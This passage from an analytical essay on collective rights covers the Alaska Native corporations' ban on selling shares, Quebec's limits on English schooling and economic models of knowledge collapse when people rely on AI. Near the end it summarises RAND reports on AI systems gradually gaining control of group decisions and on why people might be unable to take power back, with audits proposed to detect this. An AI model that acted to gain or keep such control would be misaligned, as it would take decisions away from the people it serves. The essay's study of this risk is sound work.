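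Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck measured some of that lost income in *Land Tenure and Agricultural Productivity on Indian Reservations* (1992), which compared farm output per acre under different kinds of ownership. Relative to land with full title, output was 30 to 40 percent lower on plots that individuals owned but the government held in trust, and 85 to 90 percent lower on land that tribes held in common. Differences in land quality are hard to remove from such comparisons, and a tribe may not want to farm its land intensively. But owners also find it hard to borrow against a plot they cannot sell or mortgage, and some land lies idle as a result.

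Inheritance creates another problem. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse Reservation in the Dakotas that had 439 owners. The tract brought in $1,080 a year but cost an estimated $17,560 a year to administer, and two-thirds of the owners received less than a dollar each annually. It had once belonged to one person, but ownership was divided among heirs at each death, and no one could easily buy the others out. The tract had the drawbacks of private ownership without its main advantage, because its individual owners could not trade it.

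### The Alaska settlement

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 avoided that outcome by giving land to companies instead of individuals. Worl and Kendall-Miller write that Alaska Natives saw the settlement as a path to self-determination, while Congress saw a chance to assimilate them through corporations, cash and private title. The Act extinguished Native claims to land across the state. In return, twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations received about 44 million acres, and the settlement paid $962.5 million. Blair (2016), in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, explains that eligible people alive on December 18, 1971 got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents got another 100 in a village corporation. Shareholders could not sell their shares for twenty years.

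When a shareholder dies, the heirs divide the shares, but the company still manages the land as one property. Linxwiler (2007), in *The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act at 35*, reports that the major companies had combined revenues of $4.47 billion in 2004 and paid $117.5 million in dividends. Much of their growth came from government contracts and oilfield services, so it does not show that the sale ban helped, only that the ban did not stop the companies from prospering. The ban does restrict individual shareholders, who can neither sell their shares nor use them as security for a loan.

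Linxwiler thinks comparisons between the 1971 Act and the Dawes Act are only superficially accurate, because the Dawes Act attacked a reservation system that Alaska never widely had. But both laws, as first passed, restricted sales for a fixed period and then let each owner sell. The ban on selling shares was due to end in 1991. Native leaders feared that outsiders would then buy the corporations and the land with them, and persuaded Congress to act. The U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) continues the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Shareholders may still give shares to close relatives or leave them by will, but an heir who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one cannot vote those shares.

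### How shareholders can end the ban

A corporation's board can propose ending the ban. Shareholders with at least 25 percent of the voting power can also propose it, by a petition that the board must put to a vote even if it disagrees. The proposal passes only if it wins a majority of all the voting power, and a corporation can raise that threshold to as much as two-thirds. *Title 43* of the U.S. Code generally limits these votes to once every two years by petition and once every five years on the board's own motion.

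Ending the ban requires a majority of all votes, not just of those at the meeting, so an unrepresented share has the same effect as a vote to keep the ban. In a corporation with 1,000 voting shares, of which 600 are represented at the annual meeting, ending the ban takes 501 votes, or 83.5 percent of the shares represented. If the corporation has adopted the two-thirds rule, it takes 667 votes, more than are represented. Blair notes that corporations with many shareholders struggle even to reach a quorum, and that many offer door prizes to people who attend or send a proxy.

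Since 2006, a proposal to issue shares to Natives born after 1971 has needed only a majority of the shares at the meeting, or 301 in this example. So a corporation can admit new members much more easily than it can let existing members sell their shares.

Congress declared that in giving shareholders these options it was expressing no opinion on how they should balance individual and communal rights. It left the outcome to them, but its choice of procedure favoured the communal side, because by default the ban on selling shares continued unless shareholders voted to end it. A corporation's board had a year to choose the opposite rule, under which the ban would lapse in 1991 unless shareholders voted to extend it. In 1990 Congress allowed boards to cancel that choice without asking shareholders.

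Even with its bias, a vote can lead self-interested members to the right choice for the group without an official having to measure the harm, which neither a tax nor a regulator's rule can do. Suppose that the invented group of 1,000 is selling shares instead of delegating, and that each sale again gains the seller 10 and loses every member 0.03. A member deciding alone still sells. But a member voting on whether to lift the ban compares everybody selling, which leaves her at −20, with nobody selling, which leaves her at 0, so she votes to keep it. If each sale lost every member only 0.005, a general sale would leave her at 5, and she would vote to lift the ban.

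The method depends on a general sale affecting members in similar ways. If 501 members would each lose 1 from a sale and 499 would each gain 20, the majority will keep the ban, although lifting it would bring total gains of 9,980 and total losses of 501. Members also have to know roughly how a sale would affect them. The vote leaves out anyone who has no shares yet, such as a shareholder's grandchildren.

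### Paying members to leave

A corporation can buy out an outvoted minority. When a vote to end the ban on selling shares fails, a shareholder who voted to end it may demand payment for her shares. But under the U.S. Code, the corporation has to pay only if shareholders approved a buyout of dissenters at the same time, so the group also decides whether she can be bought out. Dissenters had a firmer right where the ban was due to lapse and shareholders voted to extend it, because they could demand either payment or shares that they were free to sell.

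The price can be low. Before the vote, the board may decide to value the shares as if nobody could sell them, and to leave out cemeteries, land that it considers only speculative, and certain undeveloped land where shareholders hunt and fish. It may also pay with a note that falls due up to five years later. These terms can help a corporation pay the people who leave without selling its land or most of its businesses. Suppose a corporation with 1,000 equal shareholders owns hunting land worth $60 million and businesses worth $40 million, and 300 shareholders want to leave. At full value each gets $100,000, so the corporation needs $30 million in cash and must sell three-quarters of its businesses or some of the land. If the price leaves out the land, each gets $40,000, or $12 million in total, and the remaining 700 still have $40,000 of business assets each. They also keep the leavers' share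 of the land, so the low price costs the people who leave $18 million.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104–10* (1995) later created another exit for members of one company. It allows Cook Inlet Region, the regional corporation for the Anchorage area, to buy back shares from members who want to sell, if its shareholders first approve. The company must make the offer on the same terms to all shareholders except its officers, their close families and people holding shares on someone else's behalf. A member who sells leaves the company but keeps her status as an Alaska Native for other government programs.

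### The objections in the White House files

The 1987 amendments passed the House by 397 votes to 9, but officials at the Interior and Justice departments and the budget office wanted President Reagan to veto them. A White House lawyer agreed on the merits. In *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278*, Bryan (1988) objected that the bill would restrict share sales and limit what dissenters could recover, taking away rights that shareholders of other corporations take for granted. Bryan called such provisions paternalistic, an attempt to "save the Natives from themselves". The bill still became law on February 3, 1988.

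The charge of paternalism does not apply to Buchanan's argument, because he would restrict sales to protect the other members, not the seller. The comparison with ordinary shareholders is also weakened because investors in other companies bought their shares, whereas these shares were compensation for land claims that Native groups had held in common. Congress created the individual right to sell from claims that no individual could have sold.

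Another objection in the file is harder to answer. The 1971 Act would have let shareholders sell in 1991, and some of them may have planned their lives around that date. People who join a group knowing that only the group can release its shares have accepted that rule, or at least know about it, but these shareholders learned of it sixteen years after the Act and lost a chance to sell that they had been promised. Bryan also reported that officials at the budget office and the Interior Department suspected that support for the bill came from the companies' boards and not necessarily from their members. If so, the people asking for the group to have this power were the ones who would exercise it.

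In a letter in the same file, the Justice Department added that the ban went further than its purpose required, because it stopped Natives from selling even to other Natives. If the aim was to keep control in Native hands, a ban on sales to outsiders would have been enough. A limit on how many shares one person may own would address the concern that free trade among Natives would let a few wealthy members gather most of the votes, and it would restrict members less than a ban does.

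### A ban that nobody has lifted

Blair wrote in 2016 that no Alaska Native corporation had yet chosen to let shareholders sell their shares. Shareholders may want to keep the ban on sales, or the obstacles to lifting it may be too high. The one well-documented attempt to lift it does not settle which explanation is right.

In July 2009 Robert Rude and Harold Rudolph, two former directors of Cook Inlet Region, began writing to its shareholders to collect signatures for a vote on ending the ban on selling shares. They argued that mismanagement was costing shareholders large dividends and higher share values. The company sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska found in its *Amended Order Granting Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2011) that their four mailings were materially false or misleading. One of the statements at issue was that ending the ban would have no adverse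 consequences. The judge voided every signature and ordered the two men to correct 32 statements. But they had not opposed the company's motion, so the judge took its version of the facts as undisputed. Their lawyer, Triem, conceded in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2013) that the shareholder petition had failed to win enough support and that the shareholder meeting never took place. According to Courthouse News, the company had more than 7,400 Native shareholders, so the two men needed the backing of many people spread over a wide area, whatever those people thought of the ban.

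Votes on new shares are better evidence of what members want. Six regional corporations have voted to give shares to people born after 1971, although each new share reduces the value of the existing ones. In an example from the Justice Department's letter, ten shareholders each own a tenth of a company, and their stakes fall to a twentieth when the company gives ten newcomers the same number of shares for nothing. Shareholders who voted for this accepted a personal loss so that the next generation could belong. They may have done so out of concern for their own children, and the votes do not show that they would refuse a good price for their shares. But the votes suggest that many members see the company as something other than an investment.

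### What the right adds in Alaska

The ban on selling shares clearly includes group waiver, one of the four things that a collective right might add to a rule based on costs and benefits. One shareholder cannot release herself from the ban, and a buyer cannot get around it by approaching members one at a time. The ban also resists small trade-offs. The law makes exceptions for divorce, for gifts to close relatives and for members whose professions bar them from holding the shares, but none for a member who badly needs the money. The limits on repeat votes keep the group from reopening the question every year.

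Enforcement and standing to complain are harder to find. A forbidden sale has no legal effect, so the group never has to punish anyone or justify a punishment. Cook Inlet Region did take two of its members to court, which fits the expectation that a group needs an organisation to complain on its behalf, but it complained about misleading letters, not about an attempt to sell.

The law does not depend on a right either. Congress relied on its constitutional power over Indian affairs and left open whether communal claims outweigh individual ones. The best reason to speak of a right is that it explains why the members should decide whether to lift the ban. A sceptic can say that the statute simply fixes a coordination failure among shareholders and that the word "right" adds nothing. But if that were the ban's only purpose, a regulator who found that it did more harm than good could end it without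 asking the members. The federal government already holds most of the power to remove the restrictions that have applied to trust land since 1934.

Alaska's solution depends on features of shares that judgment lacks. A sale is a single event that the company must record on its books, so the law can refuse to recognise it. Someone who lets software form her opinion makes no transfer that a court could cancel, and often nobody else knows. Members can also obey a sale ban by doing nothing, but they have to practise to keep a skill. The shares and the land remain even if a shareholder ignores the company for forty years, but a radiologist who reads no scans for that long loses the skill, even if a rule forbids her to let software read them for her.

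In the Alaskan case, the closest parallel to judgment is knowing how to hunt and fish on the land. The ban on selling shares helps keep the land under Native control, but that knowledge lasts only if some shareholders keep using it and teach it to their children.

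## Quebec's limits on parents' choice of school language

A group can also lose its language without anyone taking it away, because a language lasts only while enough people use it and pass it on. Since 1977 Quebec, Canada's mostly French-speaking province, has tried to prevent that loss by limiting which children may attend publicly funded English schools. The limit applies to most French-speaking families and most immigrants, so the law also restricts members of the group it protects.

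### Who may attend an English school

The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, passed the Charter of the French Language (often called Bill 101) a year after it first won power. In the preamble, reproduced in the law firm BLG's annotated *Charter of the French Language*, the legislature calls French "the instrument by which that people has articulated its identity".

Quebec had tried weaker measures first, which the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed in *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2005). A 1969 act affirmed French as the main language of instruction but still let parents choose. A 1974 act admitted children to English schools only if education ministry tests showed they knew enough English, but the tests proved hard to run. The 1977 law instead based admission on where and in what language a parent had gone to elementary school, which a school record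 can settle. Children already in English schools could stay, and their younger siblings could also attend.

In 1982 Canada adopted a constitutional bill of rights, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 23 gives English speakers in Quebec, and French speakers in the other provinces, a right to schooling in their own language. It covers citizens taught in English anywhere in Canada. Quebec's law had favoured parents taught in English in Quebec, and the Supreme Court struck down that narrower rule in 1984. Quebec rewrote it in 1993. Today, according to the Government of Quebec's *Eligibility for instruction in English*, a child who lives permanently in the province and has a parent who is a Canadian citizen may qualify for English schooling under certain conditions, mainly that a parent, the child or a sibling has had most of their elementary schooling in English in Canada.

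A couple who both went to French schools in Quebec City cannot send their daughter to a public English school. If their neighbour went to an English elementary school in Toronto, his daughter may attend a public school in either language. A couple who moved from London and speak only English at home must normally send their children to French school, because neither parent went to school in Canada.

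Eligibility also passes from parent to child, so each exception matters more than it seems to. If a French-speaking girl attended an English elementary school, her children would qualify, and so would theirs. If she and each of her descendants had two children, admitting her would make eight great-grandchildren eligible.

Some parents started such a line by paying for a short time at an unsubsidised English school, then applying to the public system with a child who had been taught in English. This worked because the rule covered only public schools and subsidised private schools. Under a 2002 law, time at an unsubsidised school did not count at all, and in 2009 the Supreme Court found the law too strict. The replacement act (Québec Official Publisher, 2010) lets the government set rules for assessing each child's schooling. It also makes it an offence to run a school in order to get around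 the French instruction requirement.

According to official statistics, about one in five pupils whose first language was neither French nor English, many of them immigrants' children, attended French schools in the mid-1970s. By the mid-2010s, nearly nine in ten did. Most of this rise is compliance, since the law removed the alternative, and it doesn't show which language those pupils used after they left school. The law changed what immigrant families did far more than what French-speaking families did, because well over nine in ten children whose first language was French were already in French schools before 1977.

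### The parents who sued

In *Gosselin*, eight families asked the courts to let their children attend English schools. Almost all the parents were born in Quebec and went to school there in French. Four families had applied and been refused, and the other four accepted that their children did not qualify.

The parents relied on Quebec's own human rights charter, which prohibits discrimination based on language. They argued that the law sorted children by their parents' schooling and shut most French-speaking children out of a public service. Although section 23 was part of the constitution, they said, the Quebec rule that put it into effect was an ordinary statute and had to respect equality like any other. They wanted access to public English schools for every child in Quebec, not a personal exemption.

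The parents lost at every level. Quebec's Court of Appeal asked how the legislature could be discriminating when it was following the Canadian Charter. The Supreme Court held unanimously that no part of the constitution ranks above another, so a guarantee of equality can't cancel a right that the constitution expressly gives to a particular group. The judges reasoned that otherwise people could use equality to attack any law made under the federal power over Indigenous peoples and their reserved lands, or any law protecting religious schools. They added that a linguistic minority may need different treatment to be treated equally. The parents belonged to the majority and were using equality to claim something that Quebec owed only to the minority.

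This reasoning answers the parents' argument but does not show why Quebec should turn their children away. Section 23 requires the province to provide English schooling for the minority but does not forbid it from admitting other children. The restriction on French speakers was Quebec's own policy, and the parents lost because the equality guarantees did not prohibit it.

*Gosselin* shows that a legislature may bind the members of a majority for the sake of their language. The case leaves open whether those members already had a duty to one another that the legislature was enforcing. The judges did not find that French speakers hold a collective right against one another, or that a French-speaking mother owes it to her neighbours to choose a French school. The Supreme Court of Canada did treat section 23 as serving whole communities, since its purpose is to help the English-speaking minority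 in Quebec and French-speaking minorities elsewhere to flourish. But that right belongs to the minority, and the province owes the duty.

### What kind of problem the parents had

A French-speaking couple may want French to survive and still want English schooling for their son. In a province of millions, one boy's schooling makes almost no difference to whether French survives. He will go on speaking French at home and gain better English for work in the rest of North America. If other couples reason the same way and all regret the result, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

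A language is also more useful the more people use it. Parents might therefore face an assurance problem, in which they are happy with French schools as long as French remains the language of offices and shops, and want English only if they expect other families to leave.

The same population may include families who want English schools whatever others do and families who would switch only if enough others did. Suppose 1,000 French-speaking families can choose freely. A hundred want English schools regardless, 300 would follow once 100 families had left, and the remaining 600 would follow once 400 had left. When the first hundred leave, the 300 follow, and then so do the 600. A declaration in favour of French could reassure the other 900 families and still fail, because the first hundred would leave anyway. A rule that stops the hundred from leaving keeps all 1,000 in French schools, even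 though the other 900 would have stayed by choice if the hundred had. But if the last 600 would leave only after 500 others had, the departures would stop at 400 without any rule.

Quebec's experience before 1977 suggests that it was closer to the second version, at least among French speakers, who had a free choice in the early 1970s and very few of whom chose English. The eight families in *Gosselin*, though, look like members of the first hundred. They sued when nearly all French-speaking children were in French schools, so they had all the assurance that a law can give and still wanted to leave. They may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may have valued English more than the legislature did.

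Most likely, a minority of French-speaking parents faced a prisoner's dilemma and the rest faced, at most, an assurance problem. A binding rule was a reasonable precaution if departures from French schools would have spread, but there is little evidence that they were about to. Quebec could not have learned how far they would spread without allowing them, and it could not easily have reversed them because eligibility for English schooling is inherited.

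Immigrant families were in a different position. Most chose English while they could, and a family with no attachment to French would not regret the outcome if everyone else did the same. Their interests conflicted with those of established French speakers, so no amount of trust would have solved the problem. Their duty is a member duty if the group is everyone in Quebec, but not if it is only French speakers. The preamble uses the broader definition when it refers to a people most of whom speak French.

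This suggests another reason to bind French-speaking parents. A law that sent immigrants' children to French schools while letting French speakers leave would require newcomers to sustain a language that its own speakers were free to give up. Even if few French speakers wanted to leave, binding them made it easier to justify binding everyone else. This fairness argument would hold even if French speakers faced no coordination failure.

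### The defence and its critics

The best-known philosophical defence of these limits is by the Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). Taylor argues that keeping French available to people who want it differs from ensuring that it survives. Survival requires French speakers in later generations, so a government that pursues it must try to create them, for example by deciding which schools children attend. A state that refuses to favour any view of the good life cannot have that aim.

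Taylor thinks a state can pursue a common goal and remain liberal if it observes two limits. It must never restrict fundamental liberties, such as free speech, religious freedom and due process, and it must respect people who do not share the goal. Other freedoms matter, but the state may restrict them for good enough reasons. *Bill 21 at a Constitutional Crossroads* (Rovinsky, 2026) describes a similar condition in the liberal nationalist position, which holds that a nation's power to govern itself can support individual freedom if the community stays open to all its members as equal citizens.

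Taylor's argument therefore works only if choosing a school's language is one of the lesser freedoms. The duty is also fairly light, which helps the argument. French schools teach English as a subject, parents may speak any language at home, and a family that can afford it may still use an unsubsidised English school. But because that last option costs money, the rule weighs most on poorer families, who may also have the most to gain from good English.

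The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Taylor that a state cannot preserve a culture the way it preserves an endangered species. A culture continues because each generation finds it worth continuing, and a guarantee of survival would deprive people of the freedom to decide against it. The school rule doesn't go that far, since adults can switch to English or move away. But it helps shape the people who will later judge it. Voters who went to French schools because of the law are more likely to want to keep it, so their support is weaker evidence that the law was right than support from people who had grown up with a choice.

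Liberals who share Kymlicka's and Réaume's distrust of duties imposed on a group's own members can also object that the school rule binds parents who are choosing for a child. The child's interest in learning English may differ from what her parents or her province want for her. Under a rule that stops an adult from delegating her own work, no one is in the child's position.

Michel Seymour, a Quebec philosopher who has long defended the right of peoples to determine their own future, thinks the liberal debate starts in the wrong place. In *Individual and Collective Rights*, he criticizes moral individualism, the view that only individuals are ultimate sources of valid moral claims. He complains that for Raz and Peter Jones this view has "the function of a religious principle", which nobody may question. Seymour prefers the approach of John Rawls, who in *The Law of Peoples* treated peoples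 as parties with claims of their own. Seymour says collective rights raise no conceptual difficulty if they are understood as the rights of such corporate groups.

This would remove the difficulties Raz's account has with future members and with rights against oneself. But Seymour's main example is self-determination, which is chiefly a claim against other peoples and states. Justifying a duty on a French-speaking father also requires an account of what a people may demand of its members. Seymour lists the usual liberal worries, including the fear that an elite will decide what the people's interests are, and says he has answers, but the essay does not give them.

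A corporate theory may also fit languages better than professions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miodrag Jovanović holds that some groups have value apart from what they do for their members. He grants rights on that basis to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups but not to companies or trade unions. On this view, Quebecers could have a right to their language, but a union would have no comparable right to its members' judgment.

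### Bill 96 and the constitution that failed

In 2022 Quebec amended the 1977 law through Bill 96, which limited enrolment in English-language colleges, generally restricted temporary residents' children to three years of English schooling, and described French in the preamble as "the only common language of the Québec nation". The bill also purported to write into Canada's constitution that Quebecers form a nation and that French is the province's only official language. In *Provincial Constitutions, the Amending Formula, and Unilateral Amendments to the Constitution*, Macfarlane (2023) argues that a province cannot do this alone. Quebec could call itself a nation in an ordinary provincial law, he writes, but putting the statement in the national constitution makes it a statement by the whole country.

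Bill 96 also relies on the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature shield a law from certain Canadian Charter rights, including equality, for renewable five-year periods. The clause does not apply to section 23. Quebec's majority can therefore use it to defeat French-speaking parents' equality claims under the Canadian Charter, but not to close the English minority's schools.

Courts have intervened on parts of Bill 96. In August 2022, for example, a Quebec judge suspended its requirement that companies supply French translations of court documents. The larger ruling, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), concerned another law, Quebec's ban on religious symbols for teachers and some other public employees. On November 27, the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had validly used the notwithstanding clause, but that judges may still declare a shielded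 law inconsistent with Charter rights, which leaves the law in force. Lawyers expect the ruling to encourage more challenges, according to Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, notes that the court will hear a Saskatchewan case on such declarations in March 2027. The ruling did not settle Macfarlane's objection to Bill 96.

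In October 2025 the government went further and introduced a bill for a Quebec constitution, which would have affirmed collective rights of the Quebec nation alongside individual rights. It would have given legal form to a right of the majority as a group, which the judges in *Gosselin* never had to consider. L'Écho de Laval's *Jolin-Barrette fait une croix sur sa constitution* reports that the justice minister gave up the bill on June 11, 2026, after the Liberals and the left-wing Québec solidaire blocked it in committee.

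First Nations leaders had opposed it too. Their regional chief, Francis Verreault-Paul, said the bill would have written the "legal erasure" of First Nations into Quebec's constitution (Marsh 2026, *AFNQL urges the provincial government to abandon Bill 1*). Days later the Mohawk council of Kahnawake objected to another bill that would extend the language law to adult and vocational education. Its grand chief, Cody Diabo, said that First Nations hold rights of their own and that the province cannot legislate for their languages by itself (Marsh 2026, *MCK opposes Quebec’s proposed Bill 8*). These objections are awkward for Seymour's position. If peoples have rights in themselves, First Nations have them too, and a right that lets the Quebec people bind everyone in the province conflicts with theirs.

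Quebec may next extend the 1977 law to colleges, which students attend between secondary school and university. Students from French schools can still choose an English college. During the 2026 election campaign, the Parti Québécois promised to apply the law to colleges and to the children of temporary immigrants (Martin, 2026, *Le PQ blâme la CAQ pour le déclin du français*). Its leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, is now premier, and on December 2 he promised to defend the province against Ottawa (CP24, 2026, *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa*). A day earlier, news broke that the province's French language commissioner also favours the change (Boudreau, 2026, *Le commissaire à la langue française en faveur de la loi 101*).

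*PSPP would stop the children of immigrants from attending English CEGEPs* (Dougherty, 2026) presents the plan as a limit on immigrants' children. If it applied only to them, it would lack the school rule's fairness justification. Extending it to French speakers would bind people who are nearly adults and choosing for themselves, which would make it more like a rule against delegation and strengthen the objection from autonomy.

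### Territory, a lasting majority and schools

Quebec can make its rule work because it governs a fixed territory. Every public school there is subject to the same law, and a family that objects strongly enough can move to Ontario. Many groups that depend on shared judgment have no territory. A scientific field or a chatbot's users may be spread over dozens of countries, so a national rule would bind only some of them.

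A majority in Quebec has also supported the policy for decades. The Liberals tightened access to English schools in 1974 and 2010, the Parti Québécois in 1977, and the centre-right Coalition Avenir Québec in 2022. The National Assembly can repeal the rule by an ordinary vote, which is something like group waiver, although English speakers and immigrants have a vote as well as the French speakers the rule protects. Most groups whose judgment AI may weaken have no assembly that could waive their protection.

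Finally, the province controls the schools. It funds them and keeps their records, so it can enforce the rule by refusing a child a place, much as an Alaska Native corporation can refuse to record a sale of shares. But teaching children French doesn't ensure that they will use it as adults, so the province needs other rules too. Éducaloi's *Rights and Governments*, a plain-language legal guide, explains that businesses must show that French is widely used at work or take steps to make it so.

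Judgment would be harder to protect in this way than a language. People who know a language keep it up with little extra effort by talking to one another, but to keep up their judgment they have to do work that software could do faster. Delegation to AI is also often hidden, whereas everyone in the room can hear two colleagues switch from French to English.

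## Shared knowledge when people rely on AI answers

The argument against delegation assumes that each person who lets AI do the thinking slightly weakens something shared. When people rely on AI answers, that is general knowledge, such as how a disease works or why software crashes. Nobody keeps a record of what a public knows, as Quebec can for the number of children in French schools. Several models published in 2026 show how general knowledge could decline, and researchers have measured some of the steps they describe.

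### How general knowledge could collapse

The best-known model is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). Each person in it makes a decision that requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds behave, is the same for everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk an investor can bear, concerns one person's situation. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, as when a doctor sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease.

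A person who works on her own decision learns about her situation and, as a by-product, adds a little to general knowledge. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and can also write up the solution for others. She wants the repair, so she ignores the value of the write-up when deciding how hard to work. If an AI system can give her the repair, she works less and general knowledge grows less.

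General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and new software keep appearing. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when the public's best estimate of how things stand is closer to the truth. People in the model live for one period, and each generation passes on

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

where *e* is each person's effort, *I* the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and *Σ²* how much the world changes in one period.

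Suppose *X* is 5 and *Σ²* is 0.1. If nobody makes any effort, 1/*X* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so *X* falls to 3.3. To keep *X* at 5, the generation has to add 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2. If AI advice leads people to add only 3, *X* falls to 4.4.

People work less when AI already gives them accurate information about their own situation. They work harder when general knowledge is high, because it makes whatever they learn about their situation more useful. So when one generation lets general knowledge decline, the next has less reason to work, and knowledge may decline further.

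Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how sharply people cut their effort when they gain less from it. When knowledge is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. Knowledge therefore recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps falling towards zero if it is above 4. For example, if *X* falls to a tenth of an already low level, maintaining it takes a hundredth of the earlier effort. People still make a tenth of the earlier effort if the elasticity is 2, but only a thousandth if it is 6.

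Above that line, a society's shared knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a threshold, and otherwise falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy the high level no longer exists, so knowledge collapses wherever it starts. Below the line this collapse does not happen, but more accurate AI still lowers the level at which knowledge settles.

### The best accuracy and the proposed remedies

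More accurate advice helps people directly, but each improvement helps less than the one before, while the loss of general knowledge hurts more as less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a technical condition on what people initially know about their own situation, that long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some point and then falls. As accuracy increases without limit, welfare falls to zero, because people lack the general knowledge to use the near-perfect advice they receive.

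The first proposed remedy is to make AI advice less accurate by deliberately adding random errors. If knowledge is at risk of collapse, the government would suppress the advice completely until knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy at the best level. The cap leaves little room for error. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/*α* of the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, where *α* measures how fast the cost of effort rises. The trap exists only if *α* is below 1.25, so setting the cap 25 percent too high would cause a collapse.

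The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for example through public forums and open archives. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But a single AI system that gathers everyone's knowledge may not have the same effect. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that a system that updates too quickly cannot reliably improve what people learn, and that replacing several specialised systems with one global system worsens learning in at least one respect.

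### What the critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) think the model identifies a real harm but not a likely catastrophe. They point out that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. With an elasticity of 4, halving the return to effort cuts effort to a sixteenth. Doctors and lawyers probably don't respond so strongly, because licences, liability and reputation also give them reasons to make an effort. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic.

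Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that only people produce general knowledge. AI systems already add to it in structural biology, mathematics and weather forecasting, and they can help an engineer turn a private repair into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in an extension of their model, where AI adds new knowledge at a fixed rate. General knowledge then stays above zero but still falls as AI advice improves. However, a system that gives better advice will probably also discover more. If its rate of discovery rises fast enough with its accuracy, better AI can raise general knowledge.

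The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge is also open to doubt, because a patient can recover by taking the right drug without knowing how it works. If advice had even a little value by itself, people would still make some effort even if general knowledge were gone, so general knowledge could fall a long way but never to zero.

The remaining objections are less damaging. Kallel and El Louadi say the model includes lost knowledge but not new skills, such as judging AI output. They note that people have feared every new tool for thinking since Socrates worried about writing, though they accept that AI differs because it can replace reasoning. They also doubt that any company would deliberately limit its product's accuracy, or that countries competing in AI would agree to require it. This last objection applies to the accuracy cap, not the diagnosis.

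They suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. But this tests their simplified version, in which AI relies on the same declining knowledge. In the original equations, the advice stays accurate, but people become unable to use it. A more informative test would check whether people with good AI advice make worse decisions as general knowledge declines.

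In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next generation. Robbins argues that adding grandmothers, whose role evolutionary anthropologists identified decades ago, would change the model's results about stability.

One person's effort adds to general knowledge only after she has made her own decision. Because the generations are separate, it benefits later generations but none of her contemporaries. People alive at the same time are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would gain nothing by agreeing to work harder. If a period lasts only a year, so that mostly the same people come back, they do harm one another by delegating, and such an agreement could help them. The case for a duty owed to fellow members depends on which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

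### Declining AI output and shrinking human control

Baumann and colleagues model another way AI can reduce welfare, in which its output gets worse as more people use it. They use a numerical example to explain why people delegate anyway. Two people work together, and each one's work is worth 4.5, split equally between them. Working by hand takes effort equivalent to 2, so each ends up with 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5, but the value of AI work falls by 2 times the share of people who use it. The population settles with half of its members using AI, whose work is then worth 3.5. An AI user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 as her half of the drop in value, so she has no reason to change. Her partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort from her choice. The average result is 2.25, compared with 2.5 without AI.

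The best outcome in this example is for one in eight people to use AI, so even here a duty on everyone to avoid it would go too far. If the value of AI work fell by only 0.4 times the share of users, everyone would use it and each would end up with 2.6, slightly more than without AI.

Baumann and colleagues add that people who get used to AI for routine tasks, where it helps, may out of habit also use it for tasks where it does harm. They recommend detecting and labelling AI-generated material so that developers can limit how much of it ends up in training data.

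In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study decisive coalitions, meaning sets of members who can settle a group's decision if they agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions have three members, and there are ten of them. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If AI systems take three seats, they can outvote the people.

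AI can also gain control without a vote, by choosing which options people see. A hiring committee made up entirely of people may have little say if software has already cut 200 candidates to three. Similarly, the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a web search does. That finding doesn't establish what the public as a whole has lost by relying on chatbots' answers.

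In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion ends when one smallest coalition decides everything. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) explains why people might be unable to recover from this. AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These are practical predictions, and he and his colleagues are still developing audits that could check for the early signs. One sign he suggests is how often people override AI recommendations, but this is hard to interpret because people should override a system less often as it improves.

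### Unaided performance after AI help

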